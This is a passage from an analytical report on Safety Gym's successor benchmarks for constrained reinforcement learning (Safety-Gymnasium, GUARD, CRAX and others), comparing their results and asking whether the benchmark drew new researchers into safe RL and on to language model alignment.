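The objection about missing models is weaker for Safety Gym's own tasks, because anyone who trains an agent there already has a simulator, and the rollout filter shows that a simulator can also check actions. The objection still applies to real robots, whose behaviour a simulator matches only roughly. Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them without further training on a humanoid robot and a small drone, which navigated between waypoints without collisions. They acknowledge that the practical algorithm did not meet all the assumptions of their proof,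 so the evidence that these robots are safe comes from the trials rather than the proof.

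## The benchmarks that succeeded Safety Gym

Many of the experiments described so far used a successor to Safety Gym because OpenAI stopped developing the original. The later suites kept Safety Gym's separate cost signal and, in several cases, its cost limit of 25. They added new robots, camera images and much faster simulation, but most were less focused on the harm an agent does while it learns.

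### What became of OpenAI's code

In its release post of November 2019, OpenAI listed three priorities: better results in the existing environments, tests of agents in unfamiliar conditions, and constraints combined with human preferences. It was also hiring people to work on safe exploration. Some work followed, including the 2020 paper on PID Lagrangian control, which Safety Gym co-author Joshua Achiam co-wrote. But the package never grew beyond its three robots and three main tasks. OpenAI now labels the code an archive and expects no updates. The last recorded change to the repository dates from 2 April 2023, though the record does not show whether it affected the code. OpenAI evidently stopped developing the tool, but it may have continued research on constraints.

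Safety Gym's underlying software also became outdated. Safety Gym runs the MuJoCo simulator through mujoco-py, another OpenAI library. According to Ecosyste.ms' *mujoco-py* page, OpenAI has deprecated that library, which does not support MuJoCo versions after 2.1.0. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the library depends on specific versions of a compiler, and that Safety Gym's old version of NumPy, a standard package for numerical work, conflicts with newer software.

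### Safety-Gymnasium

Ji and colleagues at Peking University rebuilt Safety Gym to use MuJoCo directly and install with one command. They kept the Point, Car and Doggo robots, the Goal, Button and Push tasks, the three difficulty levels and the obstacles. Their tests used the same cost limit of 25.

Safety-Gymnasium also fixed some problems in Safety Gym. The Point and Car robots had tended to shake as they moved, and new model settings reduced this. Another fix addressed a bug that kept Safety Gym's optional ray-tracing lidar from detecting low objects, which would not have affected experiments with the default lidar. Safety-Gymnasium also made the cost easier to use by returning it as a separate output next to the reward, as Ecosyste.ms' *safety-gymnasium* page documents. In Safety Gym, a program had to look it up among miscellaneous information about each step.

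Ji and colleagues also objected to costs that can only be 0 or 1, because nudging a vase then counts the same as knocking it across the room. Costs that reflect the size of the damage would be more informative, but a limit of 25 would no longer correspond to 25 unsafe steps, and results would be hard to compare with those from 2019.

The new tasks went well beyond navigation:

- **Speed limits.** Six simulated robots earn reward for running fast and incur a cost of 1 for each step above a set speed. Researchers already used such tasks widely, but no standard library contained them.
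- **Several agents.** Two or more agents control one body. One might move the front legs of a four-legged robot while another moves the back legs. They share a reward, but each has its own costs and limits.
- **Robot hands.** One hand throws a ball and the other catches it. A joint in the forefinger that can normally turn 20 degrees to either side has to stay within 10.
- **Vision.** The agent sees colour images, with or without depth, of a building site or a racetrack. OpenAI had supported images only minimally and had not tested them extensively.

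The published results cover only part of this range. Ji and colleagues tested algorithms in 54 environments: 40 navigation tasks, 6 single-agent running tasks and 8 multi-agent running tasks. They did not include the vision or robot-hand tasks, so the paper gave later researchers no baseline scores for those tasks.

Speed limits were much easier to respect than obstacles. Eight constrained algorithms were tested on six running tasks and 20 level 1 navigation tasks. They stayed within the cost limit in 44 of the 48 running results, but in only 73 of the 160 navigation results. Ji and colleagues link the unstable navigation results to the random layout, which changes every episode.

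Doggo was still difficult. In DoggoGoal1, CPO had the best result within the limit, earning 30% of PPO's return. In DoggoButton1, no algorithm that met the limit earned more than 2% of PPO's return.

### One algorithm, several implementations

Safety-Gymnasium comes with SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms for one or several agents. Ji and colleagues compared some of them with older code for the same methods, including OpenAI's. These are the results for PointGoal1, with return as a share of PPO's and cost as a multiple of the limit:

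| Algorithm | SafePO: return / cost | OpenAI's code: return / cost |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.78 / 1.10 | 0.81 / 1.99 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.72 / 0.91 | 0.65 / 0.94 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.47 / 1.50 | 0.66 / 0.77 |

A third implementation of CPO earned 28% of PPO's return, and its cost was about twice the limit. Ji and colleagues concluded that SafePO equals or outperforms the older code. That conclusion is fair for CPO, whose cost in SafePO was little more than half as high as with OpenAI's code. But for PPO-Lagrangian, OpenAI's version earned a higher return and met the cost limit, while SafePO's exceeded it by 50%.

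In this task, the choice of implementation changed CPO's cost more than the new algorithms in many papers change results. A researcher who compares a new method with a weak implementation of an old one can easily find an improvement that isn't there. A shared library helps because it at least gives everyone the same baseline.

Safety-Gymnasium now shows signs of becoming outdated too. Its last change was in February 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Safety-Gymnasium* page. Users have to download the newest vision and robot-hand environments manually because the files are too large for PyPI. The package also requires exact versions of several other programs, including MuJoCo 2.3.0, and does not support Python 3.11. Outdated dependencies like these made Safety Gym hard to install.

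### Suites with other aims

*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) addressed the complaint that every paper used its own test tasks. The suite collects environments from earlier work in one code base and runs on a different simulator, PyBullet. Its tasks include Circle and Gather, which Achiam and colleagues used in 2017, and robots incur additional costs for exceeding a speed limit. Gronauer tested five algorithms but did not cover safe exploration during training, although the software would allow such tests. As of August 2024, the project's Ecosyste.ms page recorded no changes after July 2023.

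Yuan, Hall and colleagues designed safe-control-gym (2022) for both learning-based control and RL. Its systems are simple, such as a pole on a cart or a small quadrotor. Users can set limits on a robot's state and on the commands it receives. They can also add disturbances or change the robot's inertia to test whether a controller stays safe when the machine differs from the model. The software requirements reflect an audience of control engineers. Ecosyste.ms' *safe-control-gym* page, which covers a copy of the project, lists tools for optimal control, convex optimization and Gaussian processes.

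Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) at Carnegie Mellon University built the GUARD suite partly because of that simplicity. They also objected that Safety Gym had no drones or robot arms and no tasks with complex interactions. They extended its code with eight robots, including a drone, two arms and a humanoid. In the new Chase task, the robot follows moving targets, and in Defense it keeps them out of a protected circle. Some hazards float in three dimensions, and others, called ghosts, slowly pursue the robot.

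GUARD's tests set the target cost to zero. Every algorithm uses TRPO to improve reward, so that differences in results come from how each one handles safety. CPO and the Lagrangian methods did not reach zero violations. The Lagrangian methods were generally safest but lost a lot of reward with complex robots, while CPO kept its reward but was less safe, much as in OpenAI's 2019 tests.

Another of GUARD's conclusions, that constrained algorithms cope well with harder constraints, is weaker. Zhao and colleagues inferred it because most of these algorithms had lower normalized costs when ghosts replaced stationary hazards. But the normalized cost is an algorithm's cost divided by TRPO's, and TRPO's cost rose because ghosts are harder to avoid. If TRPO's cost doubles from 50 to 100 and a constrained agent's rises from 20 to 30, the agent's normalized cost falls from 0.4 to 0.3 even though its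 actual cost has risen.

Two suites from 2025 apply constrained RL outside robotics. HASARD, by Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, uses ViZDoom, a research version of the shooter game Doom, to test whether agents can learn safe behaviour from images. SafeOR-Gym, by Ramanujam and colleagues, contains practical problems from operations research, the field where the theory of CMDPs developed.

### CRAX

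By this time, researchers in other branches of RL had moved their simulations onto graphics processors (GPUs), which can run thousands of copies of an environment at once, but safe RL still relied mostly on ordinary processors. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, June 2026), a suite from Eindhoven University of Technology, was designed to bring safe RL onto GPUs, and it runs both the simulation and the training there. There is also a GPU version of the original Safety Gym, *mjx-safety-gym*, on PyPI.

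CRAX has eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. Goal, Push, Circle and Velocity come from Safety-Gymnasium. The other four are new:

| New task | What the robot has to do | What makes it harder from level 1 to level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | A humanoid moves forward below a low ceiling | The height limit falls from 1.30 to 1.00 metres |
| Lift | A six-legged robot walks without using certain feet | The number of forbidden feet rises from 2 to 4 |
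| Pathway | A two-legged robot steps between hazards | The largest gap between hazards shrinks from 6 to 2 metres |
| Reach | A robot arm touches a target without crossing hazards | The number of hazards rises from 4 to 10 |

Tomilin and colleagues claim that training on CRAX is up to 200 times faster than on comparable suites. They measured simulation speed in three tasks that also exist in Safety-Gymnasium. Safety-Gymnasium peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second and CRAX at about 340,000 to a million, making CRAX 25 to 180 times as fast. This advantage depends on running many copies in parallel, and Safety-Gymnasium was faster with only a few. At a million steps per second, the ten million steps of a 2019 Point run take ten seconds to simulate.

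The speed allowed much larger experiments. Tomilin and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with seven safe RL methods, running each method ten times per task and level for 500 million steps per run. The 1,920 runs totaled almost a trillion steps and took two weeks on one GPU. They estimate that the same work on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year.

### Results on CRAX

A method wins a task if it earns the highest reward among the methods whose average cost is below 25. The safe percentage is the share of tasks in which the method's cost is below 25.

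| Method | Total wins | Wins at levels 1, 2 and 3 | Safe overall | Safe at levels 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 2, 3, 3 | 71% | 62%, 75%, 75% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 83% | 75%, 88%, 88% |
| CRPO | 3 | 1, 2, 0 | 58% | 75%, 62%, 38% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 2, 0, 0 | 96% | 88%, 100%, 100% |
| PPO, which ignores cost | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 12% | 25%, 12%, 0% |
| PPO with PID Lagrangian control | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 79% | 100%, 50%, 88% |
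| PPOCost, a fixed penalty | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 88%, 38%, 25% |
| PPO with Sauté RL | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 25% | 38%, 25%, 12% |

P3O raises its penalty on cost when the agent breaks the limit. CRPO improves reward while the estimated cost is within the limit and otherwise reduces cost. No method dominated. PPO-Lagrangian, the oldest constrained method here, was the most reliably safe but often earned little reward. In Push at level 3, it scored 5.8, against 40.8 for FOCOPS, which also met the limit. But FOCOPS barely learned to walk in Lift and Pathway.

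The safe percentages exaggerate some differences, because many results lie close to the cost limit of 25. In Goal at level 1, FOCOPS had the highest reward of any constrained method, 37.2, but its cost was 25.1, so PPO-Lagrangian won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. PID control's five failures all had costs between 25.2 and 26.5. If the threshold for a safe result had been 27, PID control and PPO-Lagrangian would have scored 100%. PPO, by contrast, had a cost of 461 in Push at level 3.

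Some wins also mean little. PPO, which does not optimise for safety, won two contests because its ordinary behaviour happened to stay within the limit. In Lift at level 3, P3O won with a reward of 0.1, while PPO earned 15.6 by exceeding the limit.

General training settings could also change the ranking. PPO's clip range limits how much the policy can change in one update. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1, the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PID control and P3O in Push at level 1 rose from between 25 and 34 to more than 81, while their costs hardly changed. All three then had higher rewards than FOCOPS, which had ranked first on that task at every level in the main comparison. The clip range has nothing to do with safety, so part of FOCOPS's advantage probably came from the other methods' tuning.

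Sauté RL's settings may also have hurt its results. The main tests set its penalty for exceeding the cost budget to 1 per step. In Goal, the cost was above 90 with a penalty of 1 or 5, and fell to 12 with a penalty of 20. The reported reward at 20 was negative, though that figure may include the penalties themselves.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Training is partly random, so two runs of the same algorithm can end very differently. Tomilin and colleagues ran every method 20 times in each level 1 task and calculated how uncertain the average score would have been with fewer runs. The 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the average to either side with two runs, 40% with three, and 22% with five, and further runs narrowed it much less.

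Ray and colleagues used three runs per environment in 2019. The CRAX figures come from different tasks and can't be applied directly to those results, but they are a reason for caution about a single environment's score. Averages over 18 environments are more reliable. Results from a few runs can also look more certain than they are. In Reach and Push, the interval was narrower after three runs than after 20, because the first three happened to give similar results.

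### Learning from images

All of these agents received lists of numbers, including lidar readings, but a real robot may have only a camera. Tomilin and colleagues therefore trained PPO and three safe methods on 64-by-64-pixel images, either from a camera on the robot or from an external camera pointed at it.

In five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images. In Goal, Push and Circle, rewards were lower with the robot's own camera than with the lists of numbers, and lowest with the outside camera. The constrained methods also met the cost limit less reliably. Tomilin and colleagues call safe learning from pixels largely unsolved.

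That conclusion needs two qualifications. PPO failed in the same five tasks, so the problem there was learning from images, with or without a cost limit. The tests also left out model-based methods such as LAMBDA, which met the limit throughout SG6 with images of the same size. LAMBDA might do better in CRAX than the methods tested, but the tasks differ from those in SG6.

### What the suites have in common

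| Suite | Makers | Year | Domain | What the constraints cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Ray and colleagues, OpenAI | 2019 | Robot navigation | Hazards, collisions, wrong buttons |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Gronauer | 2022 | Robot navigation | Unsafe areas, speed |
| safe-control-gym | Yuan and colleagues | 2022 | Carts with poles, quadrotors | States and control commands |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Ji and colleagues, Peking University | 2023 | Navigation, running, robot hands | Obstacles, speed, joint angles |
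| GUARD | Zhao and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon | 2023 | Ground robots, arms, drones | Fixed hazards and pursuing ghosts |
| HASARD | Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy | 2025 | Shooter game seen through images | Unsafe events in the game |
| SafeOR-Gym | Ramanujam and colleagues | 2025 | Operations research | Average total cost |
| CRAX | Tomilin and colleagues, Eindhoven | 2026 | Navigation, walking, reaching | Hazards, speed, height, foot contact, boundaries |

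The most lasting part of Safety Gym is its separation of cost from reward, which no longer depends on any particular robot or simulator. Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX also kept the three difficulty levels, the lidar and the Lagrangian baselines. CRAX's eight tasks include neither Doggo nor the Button task.

CRAX keeps Safety Gym's cost limit of 25, but the limit no longer means the same thing. In Safety Gym, it allowed 25 unsafe steps out of 1,000. CRAX's episodes last from 200 steps in Reach to 2,000 in Push, so if each unsafe step had a cost of 1, the limit would allow 12.5% of steps to be unsafe in Reach and 1.25% in Push. In several tasks, the cost also varies with the severity of the violation. In Goal, it is almost zero at the edge of a round hazard and reaches the full amount at the centre, so a robot can stay inside hazards for far more than 25 steps and still meet the limit.

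Scores on tasks with the same name may not be comparable either. Tomilin and colleagues made the Goal and Push tasks harder in CRAX than in Safety-Gymnasium and warn that scores in the two suites can't be compared. They did closely match one task, in which a four-legged robot must keep to a speed limit. On that task, PPO-Lagrangian ended with a reward near 3,000 and a cost near 25 in both suites, although it reached that reward in about half as many steps in CRAX.

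The greatest change concerns harm during training. GUARD still reports the cost rate, which Ray and colleagues introduced for agents that train in the real world. CRAX's speed is useful mainly when an agent trains in simulation and only the finished policy controls a real machine. At OpenAI's old target of 2.5% unsafe steps, one CRAX run of 500 million steps could include 12.5 million unsafe steps, which do no harm if all training happens in the simulator.

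Tomilin and colleagues measured violations during training, and P3O, the method with the most wins, generally had the largest violations. PID control exceeded the limit less than the plain Lagrangian method in every task where either exceeded it, which supports Stooke and colleagues' 2020 result. But Tomilin and colleagues' measure includes only cost above the limit, an approach that Ray and colleagues had rejected. An agent that took 24 unsafe steps in each of 10,000 training episodes would score zero violations, while Safety Gym's cost rate would include all 240,000 unsafe steps.

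## Whether the benchmark brought in new researchers

Researchers released at least seven successors to Safety Gym between 2022 and 2026, so work on constrained RL continued after OpenAI stopped developing the code. It is less clear whether Safety Gym made the field larger. OpenAI introduced the suite to measure progress and wrote in the code's instructions that it aimed to accelerate research. Research can speed up because more people join the field or because existing researchers can compare their results more easily. No published study has isolated the benchmark's effect on the size of the field. The evidence is indirect and consists of publication counts, citations, downloads and the careers of people who used the benchmark.

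### Three explanations

Safety Gym deserves the most credit for the growth of safe RL if it recruited people who would otherwise have worked on something else. Its free tasks, working baseline algorithms and association with OpenAI may have persuaded them. A second explanation is that most users already worked on safe RL or safe control and adopted the benchmark because they had no shared tasks. A third is that safe RL grew along with deep RL and robotics, and would have done so without the benchmark.

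| Explanation | Timing of growth | Authors | Safe RL's share of all RL papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Speeds up a year or two after November 2019 | Many people with no earlier work on safety | Rises faster after 2019 than before |
| Common test | No clear change, but papers switch to the same tasks | Mostly people who already worked on safety | Little change |
| General growth | Starts with the rise of deep RL and continues smoothly through 2019 | Many newcomers, as in other branches of RL | Roughly constant |

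All three can be partly true. The arrival of newcomers is poor evidence of recruitment on its own, because any branch of a fast-growing field gains them. Safety Gym recruited researchers only if safe RL gained more newcomers than similar branches did, and Safety Gym was the reason. The delay in the first row allows for the time it takes to learn a new subject, run experiments and get a paper through peer review.

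### How much of the growth came first

Research on safe exploration was already growing when OpenAI released Safety Gym. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted papers published up to the end of 2019, using data they collected about nine weeks after the release. They found a significant increase in AI safety research since 2015 and named safe exploration among the smaller topics with strong growth. Safety Gym could have influenced almost none of those papers. The researchers expected the topic to become more active and recommended building many varied simulations and benchmarks.

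Two years later, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues at the University of Toronto described the same trend from a robotics perspective. In *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), they reported a steep rise in work on safe learning over the previous five years, from both control engineers and RL researchers. Safety Gym existed for only about the last two of those years. They also wrote that safe RL had grown from tens of papers to more than a thousand since the field was last reviewed, presumably in García and Fernández's 2015 survey. But they gave no yearly figures, so their article does not show how much of the rise came before Safety Gym's release in November 2019.

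The literature mapping by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues allows a count by year. They searched six digital libraries for papers on safe or risk-sensitive RL published between January 2017 and August 2022. The search returned 418 different papers, and they kept 72 after checking each for relevance. The last column of the table extends a straight line fitted to the first three years.

| Year | Papers in the mapping | Straight line fitted to 2017–2019 |
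|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 | 3 |
| 2018 | 9 | 7 |
| 2019 | 10 | 11 |
| 2020 | 14 | 15 |
| 2021 | 22 | 19 |
| 2022 | 15 by August, equal to 22.5 a year | 23 |

Of the 72 papers, 51 appeared in 2020 or later. This does not show that Safety Gym brought in new researchers, because a steadily growing field always has most of its papers in the latest years. A large wave of new researchers should have pushed the counts for 2021 and 2022 well above the trend line, but they are close to it.

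The mapping could easily miss a moderate effect. The line has only three points, one of them a count of two, and a yearly count of 22 can vary by four or five through chance alone. The search terms were also unfavourable to Safety Gym, since they included "safe reinforcement learning" and "safe RL" but not "constrained reinforcement learning", the framework that Ray and colleagues promoted. The selection was narrow because each paper had to pass peer review, appear at an AI venue and include an experiment. Brunke and colleagues put the literature at over a thousand papers in 2021, while this search found 418 by mid-2022, so the size of the field depends heavily on how one defines it.

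Work closer to control engineering also changed before 2019. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) covers methods that use two mathematical certificates of safety, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions. Barrier functions certify that a system stays inside a safe region. Kushwaha and Biron date the field's shift towards methods without a model of the system to 2017, and they identify combinations of the two certificates as the most active area since 2022. They excluded papers that used only generic constrained RL, so the activity they describe lies largely outside the framework that Safety Gym proposed.

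Their list of seven earlier surveys has one from 2015 and six from 2021 and 2022. People write surveys once there is enough work to review, so this cluster would fit either growth that began around 2017 or a boost from Safety Gym in 2020. The surveys therefore do little to show which explanation is right.

### Growth in fields that did not have Safety Gym

If general growth explains the pattern, fields with no connection to Safety Gym, such as transport, should show something similar. *A Bibliometric Analysis and Review on Reinforcement Learning for Transportation Applications* (2022) counts three to seven papers a year from 2011 to 2016 in the journals and conferences it covers, with growth only after that. Transport researchers thus took up RL at about the time safe RL began to grow.

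*A Comprehensive Study on Artificial Intelligence Algorithms to Implement Safety* (2022), a review of safety systems that depend on communication technology, found an even sharper rise. The number of studies using RL went from 3 in 2019 to 22 in 2020, compared with a rise from 10 to 14 in Villalobos-Arias and colleagues' mapping. But the use of almost every kind of algorithm in the review rose in 2020, which points to a broader cause than the release of Safety Gym in late 2019.

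Other parts of AI safety also grew quickly without a robot benchmark. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of science that groups papers by their citations, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The clusters on robustness had almost no papers before 2014, then grew slowly from around 2015 and quickly from around 2017. Most of this work concerned adversarial examples, inputs designed to make an AI system fail.

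The timing in these comparisons favours general growth as the explanation, but the comparisons don't settle whether safe RL's share of all RL papers changed. Measuring that share would require counting safe RL papers and all RL papers in the same database with consistent search terms, which none of these bibliometric works does.

CSET's clusters don't provide the missing evidence. Toner and Acharya included "safe exploration" among their search terms, examined 42 clusters and kept eight, which contain 15,197 papers. None of the eight is about safe or constrained RL. To qualify for the initial list, a cluster needed at least 5% of its papers to contain one of the search terms and at least half to be about AI. Safe RL papers scattered through large clusters on deep RL would have fallen below 5%, and a cluster that grouped them with control engineering papers might have been less than half about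 AI. The absence of a safe RL cluster therefore doesn't show that the field was small, although it suggests that safe RL was not yet a distinct and easily recognized branch of AI.

### Citations

Citations are better evidence that researchers knew of Safety Gym. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and used citation counts from January 2024 to choose two influential contributions for each of eight kinds of risk. One of the two for unsafe exploration was Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym paper, though the review does not give its citation count. Vignola and colleagues at ETH Zurich still cited the Safety Gym paper in May 2026.

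The other paper Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh chose was *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, which Matteo Turchetta, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause at ETH Zurich finished shortly before Safety Gym came out. So an influential line of work on the same problem existed without the benchmark.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also mapped which words occur together in titles and abstracts. Safe RL formed a separate cluster, centred on controlling agents under constraints in uncertain environments. Papers in the cluster mostly addressed well-defined mathematical questions such as stability, convergence and constraint satisfaction, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare this work to control theory and systems engineering. The cluster only mildly supports the common-test explanation, because the same words would appear whether people with a background in control wrote much of the literature or RL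 researchers had learned the vocabulary of control.

A citation also doesn't show why its author entered the field. A control engineer who needed a test task and a student who chose the subject because of Safety Gym would cite the same paper. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to look up what each had published before.

### Downloads

Download counts include people who never publish, but Safety Gym has no comparable count because OpenAI had users copy the code from GitHub, the software-sharing site, rather than install it from PyPI, the standard Python package index. The closest substitute is the download count for its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. The table compares Safety-Gymnasium with two other packages: OmniSafe, a library of safe RL algorithms from the same group at Peking University, and panda-gym, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm.

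| Package | Total downloads | Downloads in the latest 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 93,769 | 2,746 |
| OmniSafe | 28,670 | 1,239 |
| panda-gym | 142,237 | 2,310 |

Ji and colleagues' package is thus about as popular as a small robotics suite with no focus on safety. The figures for the other two come from pepy.tech's *omnisafe* and *panda-gym*. A more general collection of robot tasks, gymnasium-robotics, had 29,786 downloads in one month, according to Ecosyste.ms' *gymnasium-robotics*, nearly eleven times as many as Safety-Gymnasium. OpenAI's general RL toolkit, Gym, has been installed more than 43 million times, according to the Farama Foundation, which maintains RL software.

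These numbers don't show how many people used the packages, because they include automated traffic, such as software tests that reinstall a package every time they run. Over the latest quarter, five early versions of Safety-Gymnasium, from 0.1.0b0 to 0.3.0, made up about 18% of its downloads. Few people have a reason to install those versions now, so programs that copy the whole package index probably account for many of these downloads. The total also leaves out everyone who installed versions 1.1.0 and 1.2.0 by hand, since those versions are not on PyPI, according to the Ecosyste.ms copy of the project's instructions.

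GitHub activity also suggests a specialist tool. Safety-Gymnasium had 427 stars, which work like bookmarks, according to RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / safety-gymnasium*. OpenAI's code for the 2019 baseline algorithms had 435, according to SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents*. When Ecosyste.ms collected its statistics, only 21 people had reported problems with Safety-Gymnasium and 10 had proposed changes to its code. These numbers fit a few hundred regular users or a few thousand occasional ones. They give no sign that large numbers of general RL researchers had switched to safety, but many of the regular users could still have been new to safety research.

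### Where the main groups came from

Research groups' publication histories are a more direct test. In the table below, incumbents are groups whose members had published on safe RL or safe control before November 2019, and newcomers are groups whose members had not.

| Group | Earlier work on safety | Later connection with the benchmark | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich | Safe tuning of quadrotor controllers (2016); safe exploration (2019) | Tested LAMBDA and SBSRL on Safety Gym tasks | Incumbent |
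| Toronto | The same quadrotor work, written jointly with ETH | Built the alternative suite safe-control-gym | Incumbent |
| Carnegie Mellon | Safe control of robots near people (2014); Constrained Policy Optimization (2017) | Repeated the 2019 tests; extended the code in GUARD | Incumbent |
| Peking University | None known; worked on multi-agent RL and game theory | Rebuilt the suite as Safety-Gymnasium | Newcomer |
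| Eindhoven | Little; one current member published on safe RL in 2019 while at Delft | Built HASARD and CRAX | Mostly newcomer |

In 2016, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich and Angela Schoellig of Toronto published a method for improving a quadrotor's controller without letting it fly dangerously. ETH's later research kept its ties to control engineering. NCCR Automation, a Swiss national research centre for that field, partly funded Vignola and colleagues. Safety Gym gave these researchers more tasks to test on, but they already had a research programme.

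Toronto's researchers came from an institute for aerospace studies. Brunke and colleagues described control as the bedrock of all current robot applications and hoped to narrow the gap between control engineers and RL researchers. They thought this required realistic benchmarks on which both sides could compete fairly. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a Toronto thesis, also calls common benchmarks a crucial step for safe learning and presents safe-control-gym as a contribution. The group built it two years after Safety Gym came out. Safety Gym evidently did not meet the needs of at least some control engineers, who usually want access to a system's equations.

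At Carnegie Mellon, two researchers connected with Safety Gym had worked on safety before its release. David Held co-authored Achiam and colleagues' 2017 paper, which introduced the algorithm that Safety Gym tested, and he later helped to repeat the 2019 tests. The university's Robotics Institute still lists the paper under his laboratory. Changliu Liu had published on keeping robots safe around people in 2014, before Zhao and colleagues in Liu's group built GUARD, which used Safety Gym as a starting point for a wider range of robots.

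Another Carnegie Mellon project, *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Zuxin Liu, Ding Zhao and others, provides 38 sets of recorded experience for training agents without new trial and error. The data come from Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. Researchers can thus use Safety Gym's tasks to compare methods for this kind of training, which the benchmark's makers did not set out to study.

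It is less clear whether Safety Gym brought in the researchers at Eindhoven. Thiago Simão, who now works there, appears in the mapping by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues with a 2019 paper written with Matthijs Spaan of Delft. Tristan Tomilin, the first author of both Eindhoven suites, released the first in 2025, more than five years after Safety Gym, and based it on the game Doom rather than Safety Gym's robots. By then a newcomer could also have learned about safe RL from several surveys and half a dozen other benchmarks.

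Three of the five groups were therefore incumbents, which supports the common-test explanation. But five groups are a small sample, and a biased one, because groups that build benchmarks or publish a long series of papers tend to be experienced. A student who published one Safety Gym experiment and moved on would not appear in the table, and such people could well outnumber the incumbents.

### The Peking group and the move to language models

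The group led by Yaodong Yang at Peking University is the strongest candidate for one that Safety Gym may have drawn into safe RL. Its members came from outside the field, rebuilt Safety Gym, and then became prominent in language model alignment, the work of making these models act as people intend. If the benchmark led them into safe RL and safe RL led them into alignment, Safety Gym's influence would extend well beyond simulated robots.

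Yang was new to safety, though not to RL. dblp's *Yaodong Yang 0001*, an entry in a computer science bibliography, gives his earlier affiliations as University College London, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab and King's College London. Peking University's *Yaodong Yang* describes his areas as RL, game theory and systems of several agents. The dates of the group's later work are as follows:

| Date | Event |
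|---|---|
| 2022 | Jiaming Ji and others publish CUP, an algorithm for constrained RL |
| October 2022 | The group releases OmniSafe |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 27 January 2023 | The group releases Safety-Gymnasium |
| May 2023 | It releases Safe RLHF, which trains language models under a cost constraint |
| November 2023 | It releases a long survey of AI alignment |

The group's first work on constrained RL came in 2021, about two years after Safety Gym, which is consistent with the benchmark having drawn them into the field. Ji and colleagues also wrote that no one could ignore Safety Gym's contribution to the field and that it had inspired their own suite, Safety-Gymnasium. This is the most direct statement of influence from any of the five groups, but it explains why Ji and colleagues built the suite, not why they took up safe RL.

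The group began with algorithms. In 2021, Yang and others extended Constrained Policy Optimization, a method from 2017, to multi-agent learning, Yang's specialty. CUP followed in 2022. An RL laboratory looking for new problems could have taken the same path without Safety Gym, because Constrained Policy Optimization was two years older than the benchmark. Safety Gym probably made the work easier, and it clearly determined what the group built next.

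The language-model boom is the better explanation for the group's move to alignment, judging by the dates alone. In December 2022, Peking University's *Multi-Agent* (2022) listed Yang as responsible for multi-agent research, which it described in terms of cooperation and competition. A year later, SCAI's *Yaodong YANG* (2023), a profile for a conference in Singapore, described him as the leader of the PKU Alignment and Interaction Lab, whose aims included value alignment. ChatGPT came out between the group's two safe RL releases, and Safe RLHF followed less than six months after ChatGPT.

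Ji's publications show how quickly the emphasis changed. The counts below come from the bibliography *Jiaming Ji*. Each work counts once for every year in which it is listed, even if both a preprint and a conference version appeared that year.

| Year | Safe RL for robots and other control tasks | Language models and other generative AI | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
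| 2024 | 2 | 9 | 3 |

Both safe RL entries for 2024 were journal or conference versions of work the group had released earlier. Some classifications were less clear than they appear in the table. Safe RLHF, for example, belongs in both of the first two columns but is counted here under language models.

Joshua Achiam made a similar change sooner. The bibliography *Joshua Achiam* lists constrained RL papers from 2017 and 2020, a paper on language models trained on code from 2021, and more work on language models after that. He co-authored Safety Gym, so the benchmark did not bring him to the field. His case suggests that language models attracted safe RL researchers regardless of how they had entered the field, and that some of the people the benchmark might have brought to constrained RL would soon have left.

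Safe RL may still have shaped the Peking group's alignment work. Its researchers had spent a year on costs and limits, so they had a method ready when they turned to language models, and Safe RLHF used it. They also kept some interest in robots. dblp lists SafeVLA, a 2025 paper by Borong Zhang, Ji, Yang and others that applies safe RL to robot models that take images and written instructions as input. Ji also co-authored a January 2026 paper on improving the Lagrangian method.

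A proper test of the recruitment story would compare RL laboratories that had worked on constraints with similar ones that had not. If the laboratories that had worked on constraints turned to alignment more often after ChatGPT, or did so earlier, experience with safe RL probably made a difference. One laboratory can't show this, because we can't know what Yang and Ji would have done without that experience. They might well have taken up alignment anyway, since the standard method for training chatbots at the time used RL.

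### Estimating the growth that Safety Gym caused

Counterfactual growth is the part of a field's growth that would not have happened without the benchmark. A simple estimate compares the number of safe RL papers with the number one would expect from the growth of RL as a whole:

$$G = S_{2021} - \hat{s} \times R_{2021}.$$

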